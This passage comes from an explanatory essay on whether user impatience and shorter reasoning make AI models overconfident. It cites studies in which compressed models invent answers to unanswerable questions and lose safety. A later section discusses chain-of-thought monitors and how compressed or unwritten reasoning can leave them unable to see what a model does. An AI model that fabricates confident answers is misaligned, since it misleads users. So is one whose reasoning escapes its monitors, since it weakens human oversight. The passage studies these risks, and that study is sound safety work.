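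| Model | Method | Recognized that the text had no answer (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Training to a set length | 51.0 → 34.6 | 1,125 → 395 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Training to decide when to reason | 53.2 → 36.4 | 487 → 691 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Training to a set length | 60.2 → 56.4 | 373 → 362 |
| Qwen3-8B | Training to a set length | 75.8 → 79.0 | 523 → 373 |
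| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Averaging its weights with another model's | 68.4 → 71.4 | 398 → 95 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Pruning its reasoning | 67.4 → 73.0 | 497 → 383 |

The two smallest models got much worse, inventing answers to about 16 more questions per hundred, while the three largest got slightly better. This is somewhat reassuring because the larger models are closer to those in commercial assistants, but even they are far smaller than the leading models.

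Shorter output can't explain all of the harm. The second model wrote more tokens on this test after its training and still became less truthful, so something else about the training must have hurt it. The fifth model wrote about three-quarters fewer tokens and improved. The method a company uses to shorten reasoning seems to matter at least as much as the amount it cuts.

A single test can also miss damage that another would detect. The version of Qwen3-8B that got better at admitting ignorance got worse at refusing harmful requests, and the share of them it answered safely fell from 68.8 to 58.8 percent.

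Zeng and colleagues also tried telling models to "be concise". This lowered DeepScaleR's score from 51.0 to 48.8 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 75.8 to 73.4, and left the 7-billion-parameter model's almost unchanged. But the instruction barely shortened the output on this test, from 523 tokens to 518 for Qwen3-8B, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of brevity. An instruction that models followed could have a larger effect, as when Anthropic's word limits for Claude lowered its score on one evaluation by 3 percent.

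### Do people prefer confident answers anyway?

Users' ratings could make an assistant overconfident even if every answer arrived instantly. Hiremath and Hiremath write that raters tend to prefer confident, coherent responses, but they cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for models without reasoning, found that the models people like best aren't necessarily the best at avoiding inventing facts. That is consistent with people rewarding something other than accuracy, but they might be responding to length, friendliness or layout rather than confident wording.

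If people do prefer firm answers, latency could still add to the problem. Suppose firm wording raises approval by 5 percentage points at any speed. Training on ratings would then favour firm wording even if nobody minded waiting. If answers with caveats also lost 4 points for arriving later, as in the earlier example, the gap would grow to 9 points.

Collecting ratings with random delays would separate the two effects, because it would remove the 4-point penalty and leave the 5-point preference. Without such an experiment, a company that found its assistant had become overconfident couldn't tell whether impatience was the cause.

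### From impatience to overconfidence

None of these studies follows the whole path from impatient users to a worse-calibrated model. Zeng and colleagues began with methods designed to save computing, Yoon and colleagues edited reasoning using hand-picked rules, and Sun and colleagues changed a setting. None of them trained a model on the reactions of people who had been kept waiting.

An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues comes closest to testing the last part of the path. In it, a length penalty made a small Llama model more confident and less accurate. But the researchers chose that penalty themselves, and it applied to the response that users read, not to hidden reasoning.

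The size of the effect is also uncertain at every step. Several of Zeng and colleagues' methods cut output by a quarter or more, but if impatience shortened an assistant's reasoning by only 2 or 3 percent, any change in calibration might be too small to detect. Many rounds of training could turn a small cut into a large one, though a company that regularly tested calibration would have a good chance of noticing before then.

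### Less for overseers to read

Shorter reasoning could also make models harder to supervise. Companies often have one AI model monitor another by reading its reasoning and watching its actions, so that they can stop an agent before it causes harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) covers the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before their release. It reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The report doesn't attribute this to impatient users.

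Compressing a model's reasoning can make it less useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes test models with this problem, in one case because of compression. Further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's output helped in every case. A company that wants shorter reasoning might therefore be able to keep it readable if it makes that a goal.

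Models may also come to need less written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text are also better at solving problems without first writing out their reasoning. Such a model could give the tenant a fast answer that isn't shallow, having accounted for the exception on page nine without mentioning it. Neither a monitor nor someone counting reasoning tokens could tell that answer from a lucky guess.
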